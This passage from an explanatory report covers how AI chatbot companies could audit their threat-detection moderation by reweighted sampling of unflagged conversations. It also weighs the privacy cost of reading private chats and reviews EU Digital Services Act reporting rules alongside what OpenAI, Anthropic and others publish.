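The auditor has read one in five conversations from the first group, so each dangerous one found there represents five. Twelve of them suggest about 60 missed cases, though with so few the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 100. For the whole sample, the auditor does this calculation separately for each group and adds the results:

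estimated missed cases = sum over groups of (dangerous ones found × conversations in the group / conversations read).

Without this reweighting, the auditor would find 12 dangerous conversations among 30,000 and conclude that the software had missed 4,000 in 10 million, an estimate 40 times too high.

This method also gives a looser upper limit on the number of missed cases. The auditor will almost certainly find nothing in the second group, and with only 10,000 conversations read, the rule of three allows nearly 3,000 missed cases there, compared with 1,000 for the purely random sample. If the auditor found one dangerous conversation in the second group, the estimate would jump by 990. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to find missed threats and learn from them, but it cannot prove that there are few elsewhere.

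Threats in slang that the classifier does not recognize may well score near zero. An auditor can search for them with a different tool, such as a language model given a list of phrases from native speakers. The conversations it selects would form another group with its own weight.

In this example, lowering the threshold would not be worth the money. If the company flagged all 100,000 conversations in the first group every day, it would catch at most 60 more threats and need about 2,000 more reviewers on shift.

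### How many private chats to read

To take such a sample, the company has to read private conversations that its software did not flag. A random sample of 30,000 from 10 million is about one conversation in 330. If the company took a sample every day, a user with 300 conversations a year would have about a 60% chance of having at least one read by a reviewer. If it sampled on four days a year, the chance would be about 1%.

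Many users would object to a company reading even 1% of unflagged conversations, but a company that reads none has little idea how many threats it misses. Four audits a year seem a reasonable compromise, since the miss rate is unlikely to change much from week to week. The company should first use its logs, appeals and police replies, which require little or no extra reading of private chats.

The company can remove names before the auditor reads anything, as long as someone else can still identify the user in an emergency. It also has to decide in advance what the auditor should do about a real threat, such as a detailed plan for a shooting, because nobody could reasonably expect an auditor to keep that confidential.

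A company may have to change its privacy rules before it can audit a random sample of unflagged chats. Anthropic's two exceptions for reading consumer conversations cover policy enforcement and feedback given with consent, and such an audit does not clearly fit either.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services above a minimum size to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. The reports must describe how the services train and support moderators, and the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the required figures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common format to make the reports comparable.

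The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", which brings extra duties. Such a service must publish how many moderators it has, counting in-house and outside staff separately, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. It must also have a yearly independent audit, but KPMG (2026) found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their audits by December 2025.

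The Act requires companies to publish the error rate of their software but not of their reviewers. A company could comply without measuring how often its reviewers miss a threat. If it calculates the software's error rate by treating reviewers' verdicts as correct, their mistakes will distort the published figure.

Article 18 of the Act requires services that store users' material to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it does not require them to publish how often they do so.

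It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots, because lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for services that carry or store content from their users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT search, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic reports only on certain features of Claude.ai and says the required format does not always suit such a service.

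A company's size also matters, because the EU's Digital Services Act has additional reporting rules for very large services, those with at least 45 million EU users. Anthropic says it is well below that number. OpenAI publishes a European user count for ChatGPT search, as its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. Its report for 2025 cites the Act's general reporting rules, not the additional ones.

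### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes its DSA figures in spreadsheets, and readers need the cover letter to interpret them. The company counts warnings to users as suspensions. If it takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both, and a median response time of "0 hours" can mean up to half an hour.

In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that trained agents usually review the violations that can lead to the loss of an account. Internal experts regularly check the agents' work and provide more training when they find patterns of mistakes. The company therefore had some evidence of its reviewers' accuracy, but its description of these checks does not include an error rate.

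OpenAI's transparency page also reports government requests for user data, which are easy to confuse with referrals. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. Neither OpenAI's page nor Anthropic's gives the number of referrals.

Larger companies' DSA reports mostly cover products other than AI chatbots. Google's report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. Meta told regulators that it had relaxed some rules partly "to reduce possible over-enforcement," according to Tech Policy Press. This change concerns posts on its platforms, not private chats with Meta AI.

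OpenAI does publish accuracy figures for some of its tools. In November 2026 it released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. fal, a company that tried it, reported that its reviewers had confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Accuracy is easier to measure for images than for threats, because reviewers can usually see whether an image shows abuse but often cannot tell whether a threat is real. OpenAI could still easily calculate the share of violence flags that its reviewers escalate.

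*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. The first report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to any particular figures.

Outsiders would learn more from the reviewers' miss rate on gold cases, the time between a flag and its first reading, and the replies from the police than from another referral count alone. A company can raise that count by sending the police weaker cases. OpenAI would also be tempted to publish only its successes if it chose the anonymised examples itself, so it should have someone outside the company choose them at random from dismissed cases as well as referrals.
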